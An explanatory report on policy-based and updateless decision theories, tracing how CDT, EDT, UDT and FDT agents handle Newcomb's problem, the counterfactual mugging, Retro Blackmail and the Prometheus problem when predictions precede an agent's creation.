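# How policy-based agents choose at the moment of their creation

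## Choosing a policy instead of an action

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists evaluate one act at a time, using everything the agent knows when it acts. In policy-based decision theories, the agent instead compares complete rules of behaviour, using the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and then acts on the best rule. This approach has its oddest results at creation, the first moment at which an agent exists and can compute a choice. By then someone may already have predicted what the agent will do, and the agent has had little chance to learn about the world or its own place in it.

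### Policies and how to count them

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. In the examples below, each dollar counts as one unit of utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

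An observation is the information an agent receives before it chooses, and an action is one of the things it can then do. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, in a card game from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a high or low card, looks at it, and either shows it to Bob or hides it. With two possible observations and two actions, she has four policies: always show the card, always hide it, show it only if it is high, or show it only if it is low.

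An agent with m actions and n possible observations has mⁿ policies, because it picks one of the m actions separately for each observation. Two actions and ten observations give 1,024 policies. No real agent could list all its policies, so the theories below describe an ideal that a real agent could at best approximate.

### Two rules that compare actions

The two standard decision theories differ over what it means for an action to have good expected results. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that has the highest expected value given that it performs it. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the two rules like this, with x for the agent's observation, a for an action, V for the utility of the outcome and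 E for expectation:

EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The vertical bar means "given". An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the world. The "do" in the causal rule comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent sets its action directly in its model of the world, recalculates everything the action causes, and leaves everything else unchanged.

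EDT and CDT give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only the opaque box; otherwise it holds nothing. The agent may take the opaque box or both. For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent reasons that its act cannot change what is already in the box. Whatever probability it gives to the box being full, taking both brings $1,000 more, so it takes both. It usually leaves with only $1,000, because the predictor expected it to take both.

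Both formulas condition on the agent's observation, x. An agent that follows either rule therefore updates its credences first, then uses the updated credences to compare its actions. Theories that work this way are updateful.

### The updateless rule

An updateless agent skips the revision. It scores every policy by its prior, the probabilities it had before it took its observations into account:

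value of π = Σ P(w | π) × U(w), summed over all worlds w

Here π is a policy, and w is a possible world, meaning one complete course of events. P(w | π) is the prior probability of w given that the agent follows π, and U(w) is the world's utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility without using its actual observation, then takes the action that policy assigns to that observation.

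In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) gives an equivalent formula and points out that a policy's score does not depend on any input. An agent that remembers the highest-scoring policy therefore never needs to compute another expected utility. In principle, it could make all its decisions when it is created and afterwards just look up the action for each input.

### The counterfactual mugging

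The counterfactual mugging is the standard case in which updateful and updateless agents choose differently. Nesov (2009) posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality. A being called Omega, which predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. Omega will not come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect.

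The agent has something to decide only on tails, which leaves two policies to compare: pay when asked, or refuse. Suppose the agent follows the policy of paying. Under the prior there is then a probability of 0.5 that the coin lands heads and the agent gains $10,000, and a probability of 0.5 that it lands tails and the agent loses $100. The policy is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

Under the policy of refusing, no money changes hands on either side of the coin, so refusing is worth 0. The updateless agent pays.

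An agent that updates before choosing gives heads a credence of zero once it has seen tails. Paying then means losing $100 and refusing means losing nothing, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent took the single box because its choice was correlated with a prediction. Here, its willingness to pay is also good evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but that prediction earns money only on heads, which the agent has already ruled out.

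With advance notice, the agent could have solved the problem by contract. Nesov imagines an agreement with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if the agent turns Omega down, after which paying $100 is plainly the cheaper course. He then closes off this way out, because the agent never had any notice. The forum's encyclopedia entry, LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, uses the term "dynamically inconsistent" for an agent that would, if someone let it commit early, commit to something other than what it would choose in the moment. CDT and EDT agents are both inconsistent in this sense, though they differ in how late they would still sign. An EDT agent agrees to pay at any time until it sees the coin, provided it thinks its decision correlates with Omega's prediction. A CDT agent agrees only if the offer reaches it before Omega has examined it. After that point nothing it does can cause a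 different prediction, so it declines even while the coin is still unknown to it. (Both claims assume that the agent gives no credence to being a simulated copy inside Omega's prediction. An agent that takes this possibility seriously may pay for updateful reasons.)

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game, which they regard as an equivalent problem, that replaces the fantastic figure of Omega with a shrewd opponent. After Alice shows or hides her card, Bob states his probability that it is high, and the scoring gives him a reason to state his true belief. Alice wants his number to be low because she loses nothing if he says 0, 25 cents if he says one half, and a dollar if he is certain the card is high. Bob sits in the next room and cannot see her face, but he knows how she thinks and can work out which policy she follows.

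| Alice's policy | Loss with a high card | Loss with a low card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show either card | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Hide either card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a high card | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show only a low card | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |

Suppose Alice holds a low card. She loses nothing by showing it and 25 cents under the policy of always hiding, so an updateful Alice shows it. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob infers that a hidden card is high, and her average loss doubles. She can keep a high card secret only if she also hides low ones.

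Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general argument for choosing this way. An agent that selects policies can adopt the policy of acting on revised credences if that is best, whereas an agent that always revises first cannot choose to act on its prior credences, even if that would be the better policy. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it measures success by the prior, so the policy that is best under the prior necessarily comes out best. An agent that has already seen tails can reply that it no longer holds those probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares name two causal decision theorists, Burgess and Joyce, who take this line. They accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself in advance to an action, yet have no reason to take that action later if it did not bind itself.

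### Where the theories came from

The main updateless theory, later named updateless decision theory (UDT), began as a forum post by Wei Dai in August 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asked readers to imagine themselves as an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data. Wei Dai proposed that the algorithm compare its possible outputs by working out what would follow if S returned each of them on input X, wherever in the world S runs. Any program that always gives the same output as S counts too. In his version of the mugging, which swaps heads and tails, the world is a short program with two branches. In one, Omega asks S for $100. In the other, Omega predicts what S would have said. If S returns "give $100", the prediction very likely matches, and that output has the higher expected utility.

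His first version optimised each output only for the input that had arrived, so an agent built that way can fail to coordinate with itself. The LessWrong entry gives another coin example, in which someone shows the agent how a coin landed and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. After seeing heads, the agent must guess what it would have chosen after tails. If its prior makes $10 the likely choice after tails, it chooses $10 after heads to match, even though choosing $20 in both cases would earn it $10 more.

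In February 2010, Wei Dai published a fix called UDT 1.1, in which the agent compares whole policies. Always taking $20 earns $20, always taking $10 earns $10, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so the agent no longer has to guess. UDT 1.1 is the updateless rule stated above, under which the agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior. In this report, "UDT" means UDT 1.1.

Philosophers had already reached similar ideas. Soares and Fallenstein cite David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 that agents should decide by choosing among global policies, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. They also cite Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory of 2010, in which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do given its initial credences.

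Yudkowsky and Soares developed the closest relative of UDT. An agent that follows their functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They compare the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Nobody who wonders what one of them would display for 6288 + 1048 imagines that the other might display something else. Their formula is

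FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P stands for the agent's credences and G for a map of what depends on what, including dependence that runs through logic and not through physical causes. A CDT agent applies the "do" to its bodily movement, whereas an FDT agent applies it to the output of a function. The place of x has changed as well. The FDT agent uses its observation to identify which output it is setting, and does not revise P in the light of it. Although the formula ranges over actions, Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies.

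UDT and FDT differ mostly in what "given π" means in the updateless rule. Wei Dai leans towards ordinary conditional probability, as in EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use Pearl's "do", as in CDT, on a map with logical links added. The two readings agree in the counterfactual mugging. They also share an unsolved problem. A fixed program gives one definite output on each input, so to compare alternatives the agent must suppose that a piece of mathematics comes out differently from how it actually does. Wei Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". Yudkowsky and Soares call working out the logical links perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

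### How an updateless agent learns

Despite the name, an "updateless" agent can use evidence, because its policy takes observations as input and what it does can depend on everything it has seen. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The balls are drawn one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic score rewards it for putting high probability on what happens. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two red balls. An agent that revised its credences after every draw would state the same numbers. A policy of always saying one half has a lower expected score.

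The two methods agree here because the agent's answer after seeing two red balls does not affect its score in the cases where the first ball was white, or the probability of drawing two red balls. When this holds for every observation, the sum over worlds splits into separate parts, one for each thing the agent might observe, and maximising each part is the same as maximising expected utility given that observation. In the mugging the sum does not split, because the agent's answer on tails determines what it receives on heads. It does not split for Alice either, because what she does with low cards changes what Bob infers when she hides a high one. Updateless and updateful agents can differ only where such a link exists, usually because someone has predicted the agent or can reason about it.

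### Why creation is a special case

Writers on UDT often explain it in terms of commitment. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. This description is helpful for most choices. An adult who meets Omega, for example, existed the week before and could have signed Nesov's contract then if someone had told them about it.

A newly created agent has no earlier self that could have committed to anything, yet someone who had its design could have predicted its behaviour before it existed. Soares and Fallenstein show that if an agent that follows CDT can rewrite itself at some time t, it will make itself handle well the prediction problems that begin after t, but will go on handling badly those that began before. A new agent cannot rewrite itself before it is created, so it will handle badly any problem that began with a prediction made from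 its original design.

The updateless rule has no such cut-off because it doesn't depend on an actual act of commitment. The agent scores policies across all worlds, including those in which somebody had already read its design. The rule does need a prior, however, and a newly created agent has no earlier self whose prior it could use. A comment under Wei Dai's post proposes using the designer's instead, with the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent imagines that its creator had time to write a table listing the best output for every possible input, and returns the entry for the input it has received. This agent pays Omega because paying had the higher expected utility for the creator when the creator wrote the code. But the creator's probabilities may differ from those the agent starts with, and there is disagreement about which prior a new agent should use.

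## The first choice, and predictions made before the agent existed

We leave open which prior a new agent should have and assume that it starts with accurate beliefs about its situation. Its first choice can still depend heavily on what it thinks that choice affects, as Newcomb's problem shows. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the opaque box average $990,000, and agents that take both boxes average $11,000. CDT, EDT and updateless agents all accept these averages but disagree about whether they give an agent any reason to take only one box. The disagreement is sharpest when the prediction was made before the agent existed.

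### Three agents on three timetables

Someone switches on an agent at 7 a.m. The agent knows that it will reach the boxes at 9 a.m., and it can rewrite its own program before it does anything else. Such a rewrite is a binding act, meaning that it irrevocably fixes the agent's later choices. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) distinguishes binding acts from willpower. An agent with willpower makes a plan and carries it out choice by choice, whereas an agent that can bind itself has an extra option at the start, which leads straight to the outcome that the plan would have produced.

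The predictor may work to any of three timetables:

- **After creation, closed box.** The predictor examines the agent at 8 a.m., once the agent has had its chance to rewrite itself, and then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
- **Before creation, closed box.** The predictor studies the agent's design at 6 a.m. and settles the contents then.
- **Before creation, open box.** The predictor again works at 6 a.m., but both boxes are transparent, so at 9 a.m. the agent sees what they hold before it chooses.

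The open-box version needs a more careful rule, because the agent's choice may depend on what it sees. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take one box after seeing the million there. The agent has two possible observations and two actions, so there are four possible policies.

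| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy earns an extra $10 because the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty 1% of the time, and the agent then picks up the $1,000. (In the version that Meacham discusses, the predictor pays only agents that would take one box whatever they saw, so the extra $10 disappears.)

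The three agents fare as follows.

| Timetable | CDT agent | EDT agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After creation, closed box | Rewrites itself, takes one: $990,000 | Takes one without a rewrite: $990,000 | Takes one without a rewrite: $990,000 |
| Before creation, closed box | Takes both: $11,000 | Takes one without a rewrite: $990,000 | Takes one without a rewrite: $990,000 |
| Before creation, open box | Takes both: $11,000 | Rewrites itself, takes one if the box is full: $990,010 | Takes one if the box is full, without a rewrite: $990,010 |

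### The CDT agent

At 7 a.m. the CDT agent works out what each possible rewrite of itself would cause. If the predictor will examine it at 8 a.m., turning itself into a one-boxer changes what the predictor will see, and so causes the box to be full with a probability of 99%. The rewrite is worth $990,000, and staying unchanged is worth $11,000. Causal theorists accept this reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, and he describes the commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton.

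The commitment must be irrevocable because the agent will later regret it. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the explanatory website Arbital. A CDT agent that expects to face the predictor might pay an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once the prediction has been made, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if it unexpectedly got the chance, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the box empty.

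If the predictor finished at 6 a.m., no rewrite can cause the box to be full. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full. Rewriting itself into a one-boxer is worth $1,000,000q, and remaining a two-boxer is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. An agent that knows it will take both boxes sets q at about 0.01, so it compares $10,000 with $11,000. It never uses the figure of $990,000, because it keeps q at 0.01 even when calculating the value of one-boxing. Making the second box transparent doesn't change the agent's choice. Whether it sees a million dollars or an empty box, taking both brings $1,000 more, so at 7 a.m. it has no reason to stop itself from taking both at 9 a.m.

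All this assumes the agent is sure it is the real agent and not a simulation the predictor is running. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a causal agent could reach the one-boxing policy by dropping that assumption, which is a question about self-locating uncertainty.

### The EDT agent

When the boxes are closed, the EDT agent does not need to change its program. At 9 a.m. it still does not know what the opaque box holds, so taking only that box is good evidence that it contains a million. That evidence is equally strong no matter when the predictor made its prediction.

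When the boxes are open, an EDT agent can't rely on its later self to take only one. Once it has seen the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the large box is empty. Yudkowsky explains on Arbital that if the agent sees a full box and finds itself taking both, it will conclude that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Two-boxing is then worth $1,001,000 to it, and one-boxing $1,000,000.

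At 7 a.m. the agent can foresee all of this, and it has not yet looked in the boxes. If it leaves its program alone, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees a million, the rewrite is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it at 6 a.m. and filled the box. The agent can then expect $990,010, so it would pay up to $979,010 for the power to rewrite itself. As in the counterfactual mugging, it must do so before it looks. An EDT agent can miss this chance if its first credences already include the contents of the boxes, a case that matters for the choice of prior.

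### The updateless agent

An updateless agent chooses using its prior, in which the contents of the boxes are still uncertain, so it arrives at the best policy in each case whether or not it has looked inside. It would not rewrite itself even if doing so had no downside, because the new program would do what the agent is going to do anyway. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT never recommends replacing itself in "fair" problems, which are roughly those where the agent's payoff depends on how it behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions.

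In the open-box case, this agent sees $1,001,000 that it could take and leaves $1,000 behind, though it has no false belief about the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the agent consider that if it acted differently, it might have observed something different. So when it supposes that it takes both boxes after seeing the million, it imagines a world in which the second box was probably empty from the start. They expect readers to resist this conclusion, and the resistance is reasonable, because the agent knows at the time that it is passing up money.

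Some people nevertheless reach the same conclusion without any theory. Schwarz discussed Newcomb's problem with students who favoured one-boxing because committing to it would make the million likely. After some argument, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supports taking one box when both are transparent. EDT does not support that choice once the agent has seen the contents, so the students' reasoning was closer to an updateless agent's.

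### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

The CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. can write a separate instruction for each kind of predictor it may meet later. An instruction to take one box will cause predictors that examine the agent after 7 a.m. to fill the box, so it is worth $979,000 more than an instruction to take both. With predictors that examined the agent before 7 a.m., the same instruction would only lose the agent $1,000. The agent therefore writes a program that takes one box from the later predictors and both boxes from the earlier ones, so it does not become an updateless agent.

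Yudkowsky calls the resulting theory "Son-of-CDT". It works like a logical decision theory (his name for the family that includes FDT and UDT) for correlations that formed after the rewrite, and like CDT for those that formed before it. The agent doesn't need a list of the problems it will face, because this rule covers them all.

The agent's choice depends on when the predictor obtained its information, which may be long before it makes the prediction. Suppose two predictors both make their predictions at 9 a.m., one from a brain scan taken at 8 a.m. and the other from a scan taken at 6 a.m. Both know that the agent rewrote itself at 7 a.m. and correctly work out what the new program will do. The agent takes one box from the predictor with the later scan and can expect $990,000. It takes both boxes from the predictor with the earlier scan and can expect $11,000. The two predictors are equally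 accurate, and the agent runs the same program in both cases.

Copying produces the same pattern. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the rewrite, and each player gets 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, its goals are the same, but its rewrite can no longer cause the other player to change, even though that player is reasoning identically. Both players therefore decline to rewrite themselves and defect, and each gets 1.

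Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that if a Son-of-CDT agent builds further agents, they all keep the same dividing line, the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote new code, however much later they themselves were created.

Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call Retro Blackmail to show how the dividing line can hurt a newly created agent. An honest but unscrupulous researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The system learns of this and has time to rewrite itself before he decides.

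If the system would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher could see this in the original code and would leave it alone. A CDT agent doesn't make the change, because the researcher's forecast comes from the original code, which no rewrite can now affect. The agent therefore takes the probability of an attack as given and prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that if it were certain of the attack, it would pay as much as $49 million to stop someone else from programming it to refuse. The agent reasons the same way even at the first moment of its existence, before the researcher has stolen anything, because the code he will steal is already written.

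Yudkowsky regards the dividing line as a sign that something is wrong with CDT. He compares it to a theory of evidence that follows the normal rules except on the subject of Fred from accounting, where one should believe whatever Fred says. The comparison is a little unfair, because a causal theorist can answer that the agent's rewrite can only have effects from 7 a.m. onward, and under CDT only effects matter. The causal theorist will find it harder to explain away the fact that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should replace CDT, and that two agents with identical goals and beliefs will treat the same predictor differently if one of them gained access to its own code an hour earlier.

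### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If everyone expects the followers of one theory to end up richer than the followers of another, that seems to be a reason to prefer the first. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT, put this challenge to themselves as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar standard, which Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* as measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good that behaviour is for the agent.

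Gibbard and Harper answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth does not show that they chose well. The philosopher James Joyce develops the point through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits that she would be better off if she were the type to refuse, but Joyce writes that in wishing this she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Only Irene could have had the million dollars, but Rachel took all the money available to her, while Irene left $1,000 behind.

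The answer is consistent, but Meacham finds it unsatisfying. We would expect CDT to count the acts it recommends as rational, so the answer shows little more than that the theory is consistent. It is also no argument against an evidential theorist, who holds that a predictable advance reward is what makes an act the rational one.

Yudkowsky objects that the predictor does not discriminate against any way of thinking. A being that hit CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they chose would be unfair to them, and we would learn nothing about CDT from it. Newcomb's predictor fills the box for any agent that is going to take one box, even if it chooses alphabetically. But causal theorists call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent physically does, while defenders of FDT also allow the payoff to depend on what the agent is disposed to do. Newcomb's problem is fair by the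 FDT definition but not by the causal one, so appealing to fairness only restates the disagreement.

A more ambitious reply from causal theorists is that evidential theorists lose money too. Gibbard and Harper make this argument with the open-box case. Without a rewrite, both EDT and CDT agents take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000, while someone who stubbornly takes one box usually leaves with a million. If wealth were the test, it would count against both theories.

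Frank Arntzenius goes further, with a case in which CDT agents do better than EDT agents. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. The CDT agent ignores this information because the prediction doesn't affect the game. The agent bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead.

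An EDT agent that hears it will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, so it backs the Red Sox. If it hears that it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to losing $2, so it backs the Red Sox again. It can expect to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down. (An updateless agent sides with the CDT agent here. Judged by the prior, always backing the Yankees gains 70 cents a game and always backing the Red Sox loses 70 cents.)

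Meacham replies by giving every agent the power to bind itself. An EDT agent with that power avoids both of its losses, because it commits to taking one box before it sees the contents and to betting on the Yankees before it hears the prediction. For the CDT agent, he changes Newcomb's problem so that the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. The agent can bind itself to any choice from its first moment, but no commitment can cause a different prediction, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

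This blocks one defence of CDT. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that a bad result does not count against a theory if it befalls only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham goes on to reject this principle, but even someone who accepts it cannot use it to excuse the CDT agent here, who had every power of commitment an agent can have and still ended up poor. A causal theorist can still reply, as Rachel does, that the million was never within reach. The prediction before birth does not refute that reply, but the causal theorist must now rest the whole case on it, and can no longer blame the loss on an inability to commit.

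### Choosing policies by their effects

An agent that chooses policies instead of acts can still choose them causally, and then it takes both boxes whenever the prediction came before its creation. Meacham's cohesive decision theory illustrates this. Its scoring formula has the same form as the updateless rule, but with ic(w : s) in place of P(w | π), where ic is the agent's initial credences and s is a strategy, which corresponds to a policy. Meacham deliberately leaves the meaning of the colon open. On the evidential reading, ic(w : s) is the initial probability of w given that the agent follows s. On the causal reading, it is roughly the initial probability that w would come about if the agent were to follow s.

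On the causal reading, no strategy can affect whether the box is full if the prediction was made at 6 a.m. If the agent's initial credence that the box is full is q, a strategy of taking one box scores 1,000,000q and a strategy of taking both scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, as they did for the CDT agent. If the prediction is made at 8 a.m., the strategy does affect the contents, and taking one box scores higher. A causal cohesive agent therefore earns the same amounts as the CDT agent on all three timetables. It behaves like a Son-of-CDT agent whose dividing line falls at the moment of its first credences, except that it never has to rewrite itself.

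Soares and Fallenstein reach the same result with blackmail. They consider a version of CDT that picks the policy with the best causal effects. This agent refuses to pay when its policy can still causally influence the blackmailer's forecast, but it pays in Retro Blackmail, where the forecast is based on the agent's original source code. They therefore treat choosing policies as only one of two ideas in UDT. The other is that the agent should consider everything that follows logically from its algorithm's output, including what a predictor concluded by studying that algorithm years earlier.

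Whether a new agent should one-box on a prediction made before it existed thus depends on which links between its policy and the world it should count. Yudkowsky argues against counting only causal links. Suppose that two thirds of people take one box, and that an undecided CDT agent uses this fraction as its credence that the box is full. It values taking both boxes at about $667,667 and taking one at about $666,667, so it takes both and, in all likelihood, collects $1,000. The agent chose two-boxing based on an estimate of its value that was more than 600 times too high.

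The causal theorist can reply that the decision depends only on the difference between the two options, which is $1,000 whatever the credence. An agent that revised its credence after noticing its own intention would lower its estimates for both options by the same amount and still take both boxes. This reply works only if the agent is entitled to use the same credence for both options, as though the contents of the box had nothing to do with its choice. An evidential theorist denies this because the choice is evidence of what the box contains, and a defender of FDT denies it because the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice are results of the same calculation.

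## When the agent's existence depends on its policy

In the problems so far, the prediction affects how much money the agent gets, but not whether the agent exists. A creator could also use a prediction to decide which agents to make. An agent facing such a problem has evidently already been made, and it is hard to see what it could still gain by choosing as its creator expected.

### The Prometheus problem

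The case comes from HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), a LessWrong post. Omega offers the agent two boxes, each containing $100, and lets it take both or only Box B. Omega then tells the agent that a god called Prometheus created it. Prometheus searched many blueprints for human embryos and made only those he guessed would grow into people who take only Box B in exactly this situation. His guesses were very good but not perfect, and he does nothing to people who prove him wrong.

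Taking both boxes brings $200 and taking one brings $100. The boxes are full in either case, so the prediction affects only whether there is an agent to open them. HonoreDB expects readers who would take both boxes with a million dollars in plain view to do the same here, because they know that they exist whatever they choose. Other readers will take one box, by whatever reasoning earned them the million in Newcomb's problem. (If Prometheus predicts by running a conscious simulation, the agent might be that simulation, which would be a separate reason to take one box.)

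The disagreement is easier to see with larger sums. Suppose Box A always holds $1,000 and Box B always holds $1,000,000. Prometheus creates a one-boxer with probability 0.99 and a two-boxer with probability 0.01, and a world without the agent is worth 0. If the agent's prior includes the worlds in which Prometheus never made it, the two policies score

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

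both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = $10,010.

If the agent's prior takes its existence as given, one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000.

The first agent takes one box and the second takes both, yet both may be updateless. They follow the same rule and differ only in whether their prior gives any probability to worlds where they don't exist. CDT and EDT agents know that they exist by the time they choose, so they take both boxes. Being able to rewrite itself doesn't change the EDT agent's choice, because an agent can't act before it knows that it exists. With open boxes, by contrast, it could bind itself at 7 a.m., before it looked inside.

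### What a world without the agent is worth

The calculation also relies on assigning a value of 0 to a world without the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent only has to compare a smaller amount of money with a larger one, but here it has to compare money with never having lived. HonoreDB distinguishes this from death, since a person may dread ceasing to exist but be indifferent to never having existed. HonoreDB prefers a universe that includes HonoreDB, and suspects that most people feel the same about themselves.

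Let v be the utility of a world without the agent. One-boxing is then worth 990,000 + 0.01v and two-boxing is worth 10,010 + 0.99v, so one-boxing is better when v is below about $999,990. Someone who cares only about their own life may have no definite value for v. For an agent with goals about the wider world, v depends on what would happen in its absence. Suppose that whenever Prometheus rejects a blueprint, he makes another agent with the same goals, which takes Box B and spends the million in the same way. Then v is $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $10 more.

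One commenter under the post makes a similar point: an impartial AI would not mind never having existed, because someone else would presumably be alive and happy instead. Another claims that total utilitarians should take one box and average utilitarians should take both. This is roughly right if the agent's life would be about as good as other people's. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, so an extra good life counts as a gain. An average utilitarian sees no gain in an extra life of average quality, which leaves only the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

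### Serving whatever made the agent

Every living thing comes from evolution, which favoured some kinds of behaviour over others. HonoreDB therefore puts evolution in the creator's role and calls it Azathoth, after the mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. We say that a knife has a handle because the handle will stop us from cutting ourselves, although the handle is really there because the design process favoured useful knives. One-boxers likewise say that the box is full because they are going to leave the other one behind. By the same logic, HonoreDB argues, they should say that they exist because they are going to have many children. A theory that supports one-boxing would then also support leaving as many descendants as possible, even by cheating, rape or murder.

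HonoreDB advises readers to weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they value, rather than simply obey. This would still call for some sacrifices. HonoreDB ends the post by asking readers to refute the argument.

A person should be willing to sacrifice more to obey their creator when their existence depends more strongly on whether they would obey. Suppose non-existence is worth 0, and a person exists with probability p if they would obey and q if they would disobey. Under a prior that leaves their existence open, they should obey if it means sacrificing less than a fraction 1 − q/p of the value of their life. This limit is about 99% when p and q are 0.99 and 0.01, about 4% when they are 0.51 and 0.49, and zero when they are equal.

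Several commenters reply that for evolution the link is close to zero, because natural selection worked through the ancestors' reproduction and involved no forecast of what this descendant would do. HonoreDB answers that a predictor need not model the agent in detail. Omega could find the past player who most resembles the agent and fill the box if that player took only one box, and a one-boxer would see no reason to change policy. This seems right if the resemblance is close. But few people's ancestors had children because they reasoned about decision theory, so what someone concludes from such reasoning today is poor evidence of what their ancestors did. One commenter says that a person could have this sort of control over the past only through considerations simple enough for the ancestors to have acted on them too.

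Another commenter compares the case to the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who has already noticed their urge to smoke learns nothing more about their genes by smoking. Similarly, a person's genes may affect how much they want children, and once they have taken that desire into account, their decision gives little more evidence about their ancestry. A third commenter objects that genes might shape the final decision as well as the desire, which would make the case more like Newcomb's problem. For humans, though, the smoking lesion comparison seems good enough to reduce the required sacrifice to almost nothing.

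It is much weaker against creators who know what they are making. The commenter ArisKatsaris imagines a mother who has a child only because she is 99.9% certain that it will support the Boston Celtics. HonoreDB agrees that parents would have been a better example for the argument than evolution, and adds that the argument suggests a "truly marvelous hack" for building an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions.

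ArisKatsaris also describes a crueller test, in which Prometheus creates only people who he expects will choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Suppose a mutilated life is worth $50,000 and non-existence is still worth 0. With the same probabilities as before, the policy of mutilation scores 0.99 × 50,000 = $49,500 and the policy of taking the money scores 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. By the same reasoning that led the agent to leave $1,000 in a box, it should now mutilate itself. ArisKatsaris, who already knows which kind of person they are, would take the money, even though about 10,000 people will choose mutilation for every one who does not if Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time.

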